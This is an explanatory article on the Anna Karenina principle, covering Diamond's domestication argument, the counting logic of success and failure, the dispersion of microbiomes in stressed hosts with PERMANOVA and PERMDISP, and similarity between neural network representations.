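# The Anna Karenina principle in biology and in neural network representations

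## Where the principle comes from and what it says

The Anna Karenina principle is the claim that successful systems resemble one another, while failing systems differ from one another. It takes its name from the opening line of Leo Tolstoy's novel *Anna Karenina*. Since the 1990s, writers have applied it to the domestication of animals, ecological risk assessment, the microbes that live in and on animals, and, more recently, artificial neural networks.

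Two of these uses have grown into research programmes. Biologists test whether microbial communities vary more among sick or stressed hosts than among healthy ones. Machine-learning researchers ask whether networks that perform well encode data in much the same way, even when trained separately. The shared name doesn't establish that the same reasoning holds in both fields. Whether it does depends largely on what each group means by "alike".

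### From Tolstoy to livestock

Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* begins, "All happy families are alike; each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." On the usual reading, a happy marriage needs several things at once, and lacking any one of them spoils it. Happy families are therefore alike in having all of these things, while unhappy families can each lack different ones. Tolstoy doesn't list them, and goes straight on to the Oblonsky household, where the wife has just found out about her husband's affair.

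The idea is much older than the novel. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that "it is possible to fail in many ways" and to succeed in only one, which is why missing a target is easy and hitting it is hard. He was writing about virtue, which he placed at a mean between too much and too little. Aristotle was counting ways of acting, whereas Tolstoy was comparing families. If there is only one way to succeed, all successes must be alike, but people could still all fail in the same way even when many ways to fail are possible.

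In *Guns, Germs and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond used Tolstoy's line to explain why people have domesticated so few large wild mammals. He counted 148 candidate species, which he defined as land mammals that eat plants or a mixed diet and weigh more than about 45 kilograms on average. People had domesticated 14 of them.

His answer was that a species must meet all six of the following requirements. It must be easy to feed. It must grow fast enough to be worth keeping, which counts against elephants, since a herd would need about a dozen years to reach adult size. It must breed in captivity, which some animals won't do without privacy or a long courtship chase. It must have a tolerable temper. It must not bolt at the first sign of danger, as most deer do. And it must live in groups with a stable hierarchy, because a human keeper can take the place at the top.

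The zebra fails the requirement on temper. Both Africans and European settlers could see how useful a tame zebra would be, particularly because horses in Africa fell to local diseases and predators that zebras withstand, but nobody managed to domesticate it. The central feature of Diamond's account is that strength in one requirement cannot make up for weakness in another, so the zebra's disposition rules it out however well it meets the other five. Species can therefore be rejected for different reasons, as the elephant, the deer and the zebra were.

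Successfully domesticated species such as the sheep, the pig and the Bactrian camel are alike in having no disqualifying defect, and Diamond's argument gives no reason to expect them to match in anything else. Livestock species also tend to be large for mammals, have low basal metabolic rates, and come from lineages adapted to moderately productive environments, but these similarities don't follow from the six requirements.

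Which animals count as successfully domesticated is also not always obvious. Most definitions of a domestic animal are based on human control over its feeding and breeding, yet large populations of dogs, pigs, goats and donkeys thrive without that control. Anyone who applies the principle must first choose a criterion for success, and this is also true for "healthy" hosts and "well-performing" networks.

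In 2001, the ecologist Dwayne Moore made a similar argument about ecological risk assessments that deal with multiple stressors. He argued that they succeed only if several conditions are all met, including social and political support.

### What a microbiome is

A microbiome is the community of microorganisms living in or on a host. It includes bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but are a separate branch of life), microscopic relatives of plants, animals and fungi, and the viruses that infect all of these. Zaneveld, McMinds and Vega Thurber (2017) note in *Stress and stability* that every animal that biologists have studied has a microbiome, and that it can influence the host's development, susceptibility to disease and behaviour.

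Hosts help control which microbes live in and on them. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses its bacterial partners in a specialised light organ. Human breast milk contains sugars that act on the infant's microbes. Immune systems attack some arriving microbes and tolerate others, and the resident microbes also keep competitors out by using up resources and producing antibiotics. On this view, constant regulation restricts a healthy animal's microbiome to a fairly small range of the communities that could live there. Stress might do harm just by loosening this regulation, without pushing the community towards any particular bad state.

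To describe a microbiome, researchers usually take a sample from the gut, the mouth or a coral's surface, sequence DNA from it, and count how often each kind of microbe appears. They can then compare the counts from two hosts to calculate how far apart the hosts' microbiomes are.

### Networks, layers and representations

Neural networks also produce lists of numbers, though less convenient ones. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes an artificial neural network as a flexible set of mathematical functions built from many small computational blocks, or neurons. The network only loosely resembles a brain. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs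 of the next layer. In this way, a network can turn the pixel values of a photograph into an answer such as "cat".

Training sets a network's weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error in its answers, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes those changes, and repeats. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) trained their standard image classifiers for 64,000 such steps.

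Training starts from random initialization, a random setting of all the network's weights. If every neuron in a layer began with the same weights, they would all receive the same corrections and remain identical. Random initialization prevents this, but it also means that no two runs begin at the same point. Bansal and colleagues observe that running the same training procedure twice will almost certainly produce different weights.

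Two networks with different weights can still treat their inputs the same way, so researchers look at representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a network's internal layer produces for a given input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a representation as a function *f* : *X* → ℝⁿ, which assigns to each input *x* in some domain *X* (all photographs, say) a list *f*(*x*) of *n* numbers.

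Take a layer with only three neurons, in two imaginary networks, and show each network the same three pictures:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Dog | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) |
| Truck | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) |

Treated as points in space, network A's lists for the cat and the dog are about 0.17 apart, while its lists for the cat and the truck are about 1.15 apart. Network B has exactly the same distances because its neurons do the same jobs as network A's in a different order. But if someone compared the two networks' lists for the cat entry by entry, they would find them 0.99 apart, nearly as far as a cat from a truck, and would conclude that the networks had little in common.

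Real representations are much longer. In an experiment on colour words, Huh and colleagues gave a language model short sentences saying that something was a certain colour. They took a list of 1,024 numbers per sentence from one version of the model and a list of 4,096 from another, made by joining the outputs of four layers.

The toy example shows a difference in how the two fields make comparisons. A bacterial species in one person's gut is the same species in another's, so biologists can compare the two amounts directly. But the third neuron in one network has no particular relation to the third neuron in another, so researchers have to compare something else, such as which inputs each network places close together. Several methods exist and they do not always agree, so whether two networks count as "alike" can depend on the method, a problem with no close counterpart in counting bacteria.

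### One sentence, two claims

Tolstoy's sentence combines two claims, that successful systems are alike and that failing systems differ from one another. Either claim can be true without the other.

Diamond's domestication example shows that the claim that successes are alike and the claim that failures differ can each be true without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Suppose that every species people failed to domesticate had failed because of a bad temper, as the zebra did. The 14 successes would be as alike as before, but the failures would also have something important in common, which would count against the claim that failures differ. Or suppose that animals could suit human keepers in several unrelated ways. The successes would then fall into dissimilar groups, while the failures would still vary.

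In the microbiome version of the principle, Zaneveld and colleagues propose that individuals with disturbed microbiomes vary more in the composition of their microbial communities than healthy individuals do. This is weaker than Tolstoy's line, because it would hold even if healthy hosts differed a good deal among themselves, so long as unhealthy ones differed more. Popular accounts tend to leave out this comparison. In *The "Anna Karenina principle" of unhappy microbiomes*, a news article about the research, Lundeberg wrote that the bacterial communities inside everyone are "quite similar and stable when times are good", which describes healthy people alone.

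In machine learning, the emphasis is on successful networks. Bansal and colleagues use the term "Anna Karenina" scenario for the possibility that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. This could be true whether or not unsuccessful networks are also alike. Huh and colleagues go further in one sentence, suggesting that strong models all resemble one another while "each weak model is weak in its own way". This second claim, about weak models, needs separate evidence.

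The two fields adopted the phrase separately from the same source. Zaneveld and colleagues trace it to Tolstoy and credit Diamond with making it popular. They also found that three earlier groups, working on type 1 diabetes, obesity and Crohn's disease, had each used the same line without citing one another. In the neural network literature, Bansal and colleagues quote Tolstoy in a footnote and link to an encyclopedia article on the principle, while Huh and colleagues credit both Tolstoy and Diamond. Neither network paper cites any microbiome studies. Their case for similarity among capable networks must therefore rest on evidence from networks, whether or not the biological findings are right.

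This separation has at least one exception. *Stress and Adaptation* (2023), a paper on training a network to tell cancer cells from healthy ones, opens with stressed corals and the lungs of AIDS patients, the same pair of examples that Zaneveld and colleagues use in their abstract. It also imitates the biological set-up by swapping parts of the training procedure midway as an artificial form of stress. Even so, its result concerns the "happy" networks, the ones that generalise well to new data. It shows that their representations are similar, through a proof that holds in an idealised limit and through experiment.

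## When many requirements make successes alike and failures different

Diamond's argument about livestock applies to any number of requirements. Suppose that success requires meeting all of *n* conditions, and that a system either passes or fails each one. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of passes and fails. Only one is a success, and the other 2ⁿ − 1 are failures. Successes must therefore be identical on those *n* conditions, while failures can differ.

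The rabbi Michael Abraham, in *The Anna Karenina Principle*, points out that this is a matter of logic before probability. If success means "a and b and c", then failure means "not a, or not b, or not c". He adds that the logic doesn't require success to be the side with the "and". A hospital with two backup generators loses power only if the mains and both generators fail. Of the eight combinations of working and failed supplies, one causes a blackout and seven keep the power on, so blackouts are all alike in which supplies are working, while successes differ. Anyone who invokes the principle therefore needs a reason to think that success is the side that requires several conditions to hold at once. For domestication, that reason is Diamond's list of six requirements.

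### Diamond's numbers

Counting patterns doesn't show how often each one occurs. If the same share *p* of species meets each of the six requirements, and the requirements are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change a species' chance of meeting another, then *p*⁶ of species meet all six. Setting *p*⁶ equal to 14/148 gives *p* ≈ 0.675. Each requirement could therefore be fairly easy, with about two species in three meeting it, and fewer than one in ten would still meet all six. The 67.5% was calculated from these assumptions rather than measured.

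There are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways to fail. A species that fails overall still meets any particular requirement with probability (*p* − *p*⁶)/(1 − *p*⁶), or about 0.64. The probability that one failing species meets that requirement and another doesn't is 2 × 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.46. On average, two failing species therefore differ on about 2.8 of the six requirements, while two successful species differ on none.

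The failures aren't spread evenly over the 63 possible ways to fail. On these assumptions, about 30% of failing species miss just one requirement, and the average failing species misses about 2.2, so it is closer to a successful species than to another failure. Success is rare only compared with all failures combined, and passing every requirement is the most common single pattern. It covers 14 species, while each of the six patterns with one miss covers about seven.

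### Traits that success does not depend on

Diamond's requirements don't constrain a species' other traits. Suppose we add 50 traits that don't affect domestication, such as a striped coat or curved horns, each present in half of all species independently of everything else. Two successful species then differ on an average of 25 of the 56 traits, and two failing species differ on about 27.8.

The failures are still more varied, but only by about 11%, and the successes are no longer alike in any ordinary sense. The gap of 2.8 traits would also be easy to miss, because the number of irrelevant traits on which a given pair differs typically strays from 25 by about 3.5 through chance alone. Whether successes look alike therefore depends on which traits someone measures. Livestock fit this picture. *On the lack of a universal pattern associated with mammalian domestication* compared how the skulls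 of different species grow and found no pattern common to all the domesticated ones.

Researchers can't identify the traits that success requires just by looking at what successes share. If all survivors have the properties that survival requires, those properties don't vary among survivors, so a study of survivors alone can't show that they matter. The marketing researcher Steven Shugan called this problem the "Anna Karenina bias", and *The Anna Karenina principle* (Bornmann and Marx, 2011), which applies the idea to success in science, quotes his warning about it.

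The opposite mistake is also possible, because a trait shared by all the successes may be equally common among the failures, and only a look at the failures would reveal this. In a 2004 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researcher Jerker Denrell recalls a seminar whose speaker described serial entrepreneurs as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, since someone who gives up on a bad idea early doesn't lose much money on it.

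### Where the reasoning breaks down

The counting argument depends on there being a single set of requirements, and so a single way to succeed. Nervous systems are a well-studied case in which there are several ways. The conductances in a neural circuit measure how readily current flows through its cells' ion channels and through the connections between cells. According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, these can vary several-fold between circuits that produce nearly identical activity. Biologists call this degeneracy, which *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* describes as many combinations of parameters mapping to one working result. Whether such circuits look alike therefore depends on whether one compares their activity or their conductances.

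These circuits also fail in different ways. The pyloric circuit, part of the nervous system that serves a crustacean's stomach, normally produces a stereotyped rhythm. At extreme temperatures it "crashes", and it does so differently in different animals. This fits the claim that failures differ, but the cause may have little to do with having many requirements. The circuits may have differed all along, in ways that had no visible effect until conditions changed. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* shows how this can happen in computer models, where neurons with different internal settings behave alike under one set of external conditions but can diverge under another, such as a new concentration of potassium around the cell. So greater variation among stressed systems doesn't by itself establish that the unstressed ones were alike underneath.

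Business researchers have sometimes looked for shared requirements and not found them. *Flying high on low cost* compared successful and unsuccessful low-cost airlines on conditions such as size, punctuality and productivity. It counted a condition as necessary if at least 90% of the successful airlines met it, but no condition reached that threshold. The closest was staying out of long-haul flying, at about 86%. About 86% of the unsuccessful airlines weren't large, compared with half of the successful ones, so the failures were more alike in size than the successes. The airlines must still have had some requirements in common, such as aircraft and permission to fly them. A study can only rule out the conditions it tests, and the most basic ones are rarely worth testing because every airline meets them.

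Requirements may also compensate for one another. Bornmann and Marx distinguish a conjunctive rule, which requires a candidate to be acceptable on every criterion, from a compensatory rule, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. If a species needed to meet at least four of Diamond's six requirements instead of all of them, 22 of the 64 patterns would pass, and two successful species could differ on as many as four requirements.

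Researchers can test which rule applies, as Bornmann and a colleague did for fellowships from the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a foundation that supports biomedical research. The foundation judges the applicant's record, the originality of the project and the quality of the laboratory. The researchers used a statistical model for outcomes that depend on several conditions holding together, and found that approval depended on a good rating on all three. Bornmann and Marx also cite the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*, whose editors usually accept a manuscript with two reviews only if both are positive. This example is less clear than they suggest, because when there are three reviews, two positive ones can be enough even if the third is negative.

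Living things often have parts with overlapping functions, which is a form of compensation. *Biological complexity facilitates tuning of the neuronal parameter space* compared a detailed model of a neuron from the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory, with simplified versions that had fewer types of ion channel. The detailed model was more robust when the researchers disturbed its channels, because many of them do similar jobs. If every channel type were a separate requirement, the detailed model would have had more ways to fail.

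Failures also become less varied when one cause dominates, as in the imagined case where every rejected species had a bad temper. If 99% of species met each of five of Diamond's six requirements and only about 10% met the sixth, there would still be 14 successes and 63 ways to fail. But two failing species would differ on only 0.12 requirements on average, down from 2.8, because almost all of them would fail only the sixth. Correlation between requirements can have the same effect. In the extreme case, a species that misses one requirement misses them all, so every failure is identical.

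*Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) puts the point about a dominant cause in terms of survival over time. If a system can fail by any of *n* independent routes, and *S*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that it has survived route *i* up to time *t*, then the probability that it has survived them all is the product

*S*(*t*) = *S*₁(*t*) × *S*₂(*t*) × … × *S*ₙ(*t*).

The hazard of a route is the rate at which still-working systems fail by it, and a system's total hazard is the sum of the hazards of its routes. If one route's hazard is far larger than the rest, it almost entirely determines *S*(*t*), and nearly all failures happen by that route. But the most likely route can differ between individuals, so a population could show varied failures even if each member had one dominant risk.

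Different causes can also lead to the same result. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* gives the example of congestive heart failure, a single syndrome that can have many causes. In every case, the heart no longer pumps well enough. Whether patients look alike depends on whether a doctor compares the causes or the symptoms, much as the similarity of the neural circuits depended on whether conductances or activity were compared.

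### Fragile equilibria and O-rings

Two theories share Diamond's premise that a good outcome needs several things at once, but draw different conclusions from it. In "Singularities of the Stability Boundary", a chapter of *Catastrophe Theory*, the mathematician Arnold (1992) considers a system in equilibrium whose behaviour depends on several adjustable parameters. The equilibrium is stable for some settings and unstable for others. Where the boundary between these two regions is smooth, a small random change to a system on the boundary is about as likely to make it stable as unstable. But the boundary can also have corners and edges, where a small random change is more likely to make the system unstable. Arnold called this the fragility of good things.

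For example, suppose stability has two requirements whose boundaries cross at a right angle. At the crossing point, the stable region takes up only a quarter of the surrounding space. With three such requirements it takes up an eighth, and with *k* of them 1/2ᵏ, which is the counting argument in geometric form. In real systems, the stable region can be even narrower. *Brouwer's problem on a heavy particle in a rotating vessel* (2010) maps the conditions under which the particle stays in place. For fast rotation, the stable region lies inside a spike that narrows to a single line at its tip, where almost any small change leads out of the spike.

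Arnold's principle gives some support to the claim that failures differ, since a system at a corner can cross any of the boundaries that meet there and so lose stability in different ways. It gives almost none to the claim that successes are alike, because it describes how easily systems near a corner lose their stability, not how similar stable systems are. A stable region can be enormous, with two stable systems at opposite ends of it.

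The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his theory after the part that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer imagines a firm whose product requires *n* tasks, each with one worker. A worker's skill *q* is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, on average. Expected output is

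*E*(*y*) = *k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*,

where *k* is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if nobody makes a mistake. Because the skills multiply, small differences become large ones. With ten tasks and a skill of 0.99 in each, about 90% of the value survives. With a skill of 0.95, about 60% does. The firm can't get round this by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of a good one.

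This model is a little less strict than Diamond's rule. Two workers with skills of 0.9 preserve almost the same value as a pair with skills of 0.99 and 0.82, so an excellent worker can partly make up for a weaker one. Only a skill of zero destroys all the value. The model still supports the claim that failures differ reasonably well, since a company with excellent product design, manufacturing and accounting can fail because of bad marketing, and another company can fail because of a weakness in any of the other three.

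In Kremer's model, each firm employs workers of equal skill. A firm with good people in every other job loses the most from a bad worker in the last one, so it bids the most for a good one. Workers within a successful firm are therefore alike in skill, but successful firms can differ from each other, because firms at every skill level break even and the better ones don't drive out the worse. McDonald's doesn't hire famous chefs, and Maxim's, the Paris restaurant, doesn't hire teenage waiters, yet both stay in business. The equal skill within a firm also depends on the tasks happening at the same time. If the work passes through stages, and workers can discard a spoiled piece before wasting more effort on it, the most skilled people should work at the end, where a mistake destroys the most value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to his assistants and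 painted the face and hands himself.

### A difference between groups is not a trend

Everything so far compares a group of successes with a group of failures, as biologists do when they compare sick hosts with healthy ones. The idea that neural networks become more alike as they improve is a claim about a trend, and the counting argument alone is not enough to support it.

To illustrate this with the same six requirements, suppose a system's performance score is the number of requirements it meets, and all patterns of met and unmet requirements with the same score are equally common.

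| Requirements met | Possible patterns | Average differences between two systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

Systems become more alike as the number of requirements they meet rises from three to six. They become more varied as it rises from zero to three, and systems that meet none are as alike as systems that meet all six. A researcher who sampled only very bad and middling systems would conclude that improvement makes systems more varied. If we add back the 50 irrelevant traits, perfect systems differ on 25 of them, and meeting the six requirements does not reduce that difference.

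For the trend to continue, better performance has to bring new requirements or tighten the old ones. Bornmann and Marx think this has happened in peer review. When money and journal space were more plentiful, reviewers only had to reject work below a minimum standard, and an application probably didn't need to be good in every respect. Now reviewers must pick the best from many good applications, and they can reject one for a single weakness. This account is plausible, but Bornmann and Marx offer no measurements from the earlier period to compare with today's.

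Tightening a requirement can't increase the number of solutions. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* discusses neurons that resonate, meaning they respond most strongly to inputs at a certain frequency. A researcher could count a neuron as successful if it resonates at all, or only if it resonates within a specific range of frequencies. Every neuron that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one. But the solutions that remain after tightening aren't necessarily closer together. If there are solutions at 0, 5 and 10 on some scale, the average distance between two of them is about 6.7. If a stricter requirement rules out the middle one, the average rises to 10.

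How a system arrives at its solution also matters. Abraham notes that the principle doesn't imply that most spacecraft crash, because engineers aim for the small set of designs that work rather than choosing at random. The same applies to anything that succeeds by searching, including a neural network in training. The search itself can also make solutions similar. Two engineers who learned from the same handbook may build nearly identical spacecraft even if very different designs would have flown just as well.

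## How the principle is defined and tested in microbiomes

Zaneveld and colleagues hypothesized in 2017 that the microbiomes of stressed hosts come to differ from one another as well as from those of healthy hosts. Many stressors weaken the control that a host and its resident microbes normally have over newcomers. Which microbes then spread depends partly on chance, such as which ones the host encounters. This reasoning doesn't require a list of requirements like the one Diamond used to explain why people failed to domesticate zebras and elephants, and nobody has such a list for microbiomes.

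An Anna Karenina effect is a rise in microbiome variation among stressed or diseased hosts compared with healthy ones, and an anti-Anna Karenina effect is a fall. When Zaneveld and colleagues proposed their hypothesis, most studies looked for a single diseased state into which stress pushes every host. They accept that such states exist and apply their hypothesis only to some stressors. They expect variation to fall when one microbe blooms, as *Staphylococcus aureus* does in untreated eczema flares, when several species stabilise one another, as in chronic gum disease, or when conditions let few kinds of microbe survive. Because the hypothesis allows for both outcomes, a fall in one disease doesn't refute it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to say beforehand which stressors weaken control over the microbiome.

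A stressor may suppress the host's immune system, or it may kill resident microbes that were keeping others out. *A boom-or-bust approach* (Antwis, 2021) describes a mathematical model, developed alongside an experiment on corals, in which the effect of stress depends on whether the host or the microbes regulate the microbiome. Microbiomes that the host regulates withstand stress well but use more of the host's resources. Those that the microbes regulate use less and are usually resilient, but they collapse if a stressor removes the microbes responsible. The same stress could therefore make microbiomes vary much more between individuals of one species and barely affect those of another.

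Whether patients' microbiomes change in different ways or in the same way also matters for treatment. *Framework for rational donor selection in fecal microbiota transplant clinical trials* points out that if disturbed microbiomes have no particular state in common, a stool transplant from almost any healthy donor should help. This matches doctors' experience with recurrent *Clostridioides difficile* infections of the gut.

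### Measuring how far apart hosts are

Beta diversity is how much the composition of a community differs from one sample to another. To put a number on it, researchers choose a measure of distance, and a common choice is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity. If species *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of one community and *q*ᵢ of another, the distance between them is

*BC* = 1 − Σ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ).

Adding up the smaller of the two shares for each species gives the overlap between the communities. The distance ranges from 0, for communities with identical shares, to 1, for communities with no species in common.

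Here are three imaginary groups of hosts, all with the same three species:

| Group | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Group average | Mean distance within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.02 |
| Stressed, scattered | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.85 |
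| Stressed, moved together | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.88, 0.07, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.04, 0.06) | (0.89, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.02 |

Any two scattered hosts overlap by only 0.05 on each species, or 0.15 in total, so they are 0.85 apart. Yet their average is identical to the healthy one, because each species dominates one host and is scarce in the other two. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the stress had no effect. In the bottom row, the average is far from the healthy one, but the hosts are as similar to each other as the healthy hosts are.

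In statistics, a group's location is the position of its centre, and its dispersion is the spread of its members around that centre. An Anna Karenina effect is a rise in dispersion, whether or not the location also changes.

The choice of distance measure can determine whether the effect appears. Some measures depend only on which species are present, not on their amounts. All nine hosts in the table contain all three species, so every distance between them is zero on such a measure. The opposite happened in one study that Zaneveld and colleagues cite, where smokers' airway microbes varied more than non-smokers' on a measure of presence, but not clearly on one that took account of abundance. Researchers can also compare what the microbes do instead of which species they belong to, as *A short-term sublethal oral exposure to microcystin-LR disrupts cecal microbiome homeostasis* did in mallards.

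### PERMANOVA and PERMDISP

PERMANOVA, short for permutational multivariate analysis of variance, tests for differences in location. Anderson (2001) set out the method, which needs only the distances between pairs of hosts. Suppose there are *a* groups of *n* hosts each, and *N* hosts altogether. Squaring the distance between every pair, adding up the squares and dividing by *N* gives the total variation, *SS*ₜ. Doing the same for pairs within the same group, but dividing by *n*, gives the variation within groups, *SS*ᵥᵥ. The rest, *SS*ₐ = *SS*ₜ − *SS*ᵥᵥ, is the variation between groups, and the test statistic is

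*F* = [*SS*ₐ / (*a* − 1)] / [*SS*ᵥᵥ / (*N* − *a*)].

A program then shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates *F* each time. The *p*-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, in which *F* is at least as large as in the real data.

Comparing the healthy hosts with those that moved together gives an *F* of about 2,000, and no other way of dividing the six hosts gives a larger value. Comparing the healthy hosts with the scattered ones gives an *F* of about 0.67, and every other division gives a larger value, so *p* = 1 and the test detects no difference between the groups. (*F* isn't exactly zero despite the identical averages because, as Anderson explains, a plain average isn't a group's true centre when the distances are Bray–Curtis.) There are only ten ways to divide six hosts into two groups of three, so *p* can't fall below 0.1 even in the first comparison,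 and real studies need more hosts.

PERMDISP tests whether groups differ in dispersion. According to *Multivariate homogeneity of groups dispersions (variances)*, a help page for the ecology software package vegan, the procedure converts the distances between members into coordinates, finds each group's centre, and measures how far each member lies from it. It then tests whether members of one group lie farther from their centre than members of another. The distances to the centre average about 0.01 for the healthy hosts and for those that moved together, and 0.49 for the scattered ones.

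Researchers often run both tests. If only PERMANOVA is significant, the groups probably differ in location, and if only PERMDISP is, they differ in dispersion. PERMANOVA also reacts to dispersion, so when both tests are significant, the dispersions differ but the locations may not, as PRIMER-E's *Concluding remarks*, part of a software company's manual, notes. UW Pressbooks' *Group Comparisons*, a teaching text, suggests looking at plots in such cases but says this isn't very satisfying.

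Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2017) explain in *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses* that PERMANOVA reports too many differences in location when the smaller group is more scattered, and too few when the larger group is. A study with a few varied patients and many similar controls is therefore prone to finding a shift that isn't there. PERMANOVA estimates chance variation by pooling the two groups, so a large, tight control group makes the estimate small, even though the centre of a small, scattered group can land far from the controls by chance. Anderson and colleagues propose a corrected statistic that estimates each group's dispersion separately, and in their simulations it kept false positives close to the intended rate.

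PERMDISP underestimates dispersion in small groups because it measures each host's distance from a centre that the host itself helps determine. For a group of *n* hosts, the vegan package offers a correction that multiplies the distances by √(*n*/(*n* − 1)), which raises them by about 22% in a group of three but by less than 2% in a group of thirty. Without this correction, a small group of patients looks more uniform than it is, which could hide an Anna Karenina effect.

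Ecologists were interested in dispersion before microbiome researchers were. PRIMER-E's *Rationale* cites work from the 1990s that proposed either an increase or a decrease in variability as a sign of stress in marine communities. Zaneveld and colleagues argue that microbiome researchers instead came to see dispersion as a nuisance that made shifts harder to find, and so probably under-reported it.

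They also think it explains why studies often find that sick hosts have lost their normal microbes without finding any microbe that has significantly increased, even though the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose one resident species makes up 94% of every healthy community, and three opportunists make up 2% each. In every stressed host, the resident falls to 40% and one opportunist rises to 56%, but which opportunist rises varies between hosts. The resident's fall is easy to detect because it is the same in every host. Each opportunist rises in only about a third of the hosts, so a test that looks at one species at a time may miss all three.

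### Three models of mild and severe stress

A higher dispersion among stressed hosts doesn't prove that they are heading in different directions. Zaneveld and colleagues compare three models of what happens as stress grows, which the three-species example can illustrate:

| Model | Healthy | Mild stress | Severe stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every host moves the same way by the same amount | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
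| Every host moves the same way, but some sooner than others | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Hosts move in different directions | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Each number is the mean distance within a group of three hosts. In the middle row, mild stress moves one host to the new state and leaves two healthy, while severe stress moves all three. In the bottom row, a different species dominates each host's community, making up 60% of it under mild stress and 90% under severe stress.

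Under mild stress, the last two models give almost the same dispersion. A study that compared healthy hosts with mildly stressed ones could therefore report an Anna Karenina effect even if every host was moving toward the same diseased state. Data from severely stressed hosts would distinguish the models, because dispersion falls again in the model where hosts reach the same state and keeps rising in the other. The direction of the spread also helps distinguish the models. Hosts that move the same way at different times lie along a line between the healthy state and the new one, whereas hosts that move in different directions surround the healthy group.

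The top row may also have a real counterpart. *Microbiome networks and change-point analysis reveal key community changes* found less variation in lung communities during cystic fibrosis flare-ups and suggested that a specific microbial cause might move the communities from one stable state to another.

### Other reasons why sick hosts might vary more

Zaneveld and colleagues list several ways a study could find extra dispersion without any loss of control. One is uneven sequencing. Samples from the same community differ by chance, and they differ more when a laboratory reads fewer DNA sequences. If three species are equally common and a laboratory reads 100 sequences from each sample, two samples of one community will be about 0.08 apart on average, four times the distance between the healthy hosts above. With 10,000 sequences, the average distance is about 0.008. If samples from patients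 yield fewer sequences than those from controls, patients will look more varied even if their microbes are the same.

The usual remedy is rarefaction. A program discards any sample with fewer than a chosen number of sequences, draws that many sequences at random from each remaining sample, and calculates the distances between samples. It repeats this many times and averages the distances. *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort* (Schloss, 2024) compared rarefaction with other methods on simulated communities modelled on 12 real data sets, from soil to the human gut. When groups differed only in sequencing effort, rarefaction was the only method that consistently kept false positives near 5% in comparisons of composition. Schloss ran these comparisons with PERMANOVA, so they are only indirect evidence about tests of dispersion.

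Antibiotics are harder to deal with because sick people are more likely to take them, and different people's microbes respond to them differently. The extra variation is then real, but the treatment causes it, not the disease. Studies of unmedicated hosts avoid this problem, which is why Zaneveld and colleagues emphasize evidence from wild chimpanzees with an HIV-like virus.

A diagnosis can also combine several conditions. The three scattered hosts in the first table might have three different diseases, each of which predictably shifts the microbiome towards a particular species. The scatter would then come from giving all three patients the same diagnosis. Researchers can check for this by testing each subtype separately, if they know the subtypes.

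The groups may also differ in how much some other trait varies. Obese people, for instance, may cover a wider range of body mass index than lean people. If many microbes respond steadily to body mass, the obese group will be more dispersed even though the microbes respond in the same way in everyone. A hidden gradient like this should spread the hosts in one direction, as in the second model of stress. Sampling during a transition should have the same effect, because every host is moving to the same new state but some are further along than others. Repeat samples can identify a transition, because the dispersion falls again once all the hosts have reached the new state.

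Repeat samples also help to distinguish two ways in which hosts' loss of control over their microbes could cause a genuine effect. Each host's community may keep changing at random, so that samples from the same host drift apart over time. Alternatively, communities in different hosts may settle into different stable states, which can happen when two species exclude each other and whichever arrives first keeps the other out. A single round of sampling could show the same dispersion in both cases.

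### Comparing single and pooled donors

None of these tests shows whether the scatter itself harms the host. To find out, Zaneveld and colleagues propose giving some mice raised without microbes stool from a single diseased donor, and others a mixture from several diseased donors. If the disease only scatters microbiomes, the mixture should resemble a healthy community. Pooling the three scattered hosts in the first table gives equal shares of all three species, as in the healthy group. Pooling the three that moved together gives about 89% of one species, which is as unhealthy as any of them alone. So if the mice with single donors fell ill and the mice with pooled donors didn't, the harm would come from the scatter.

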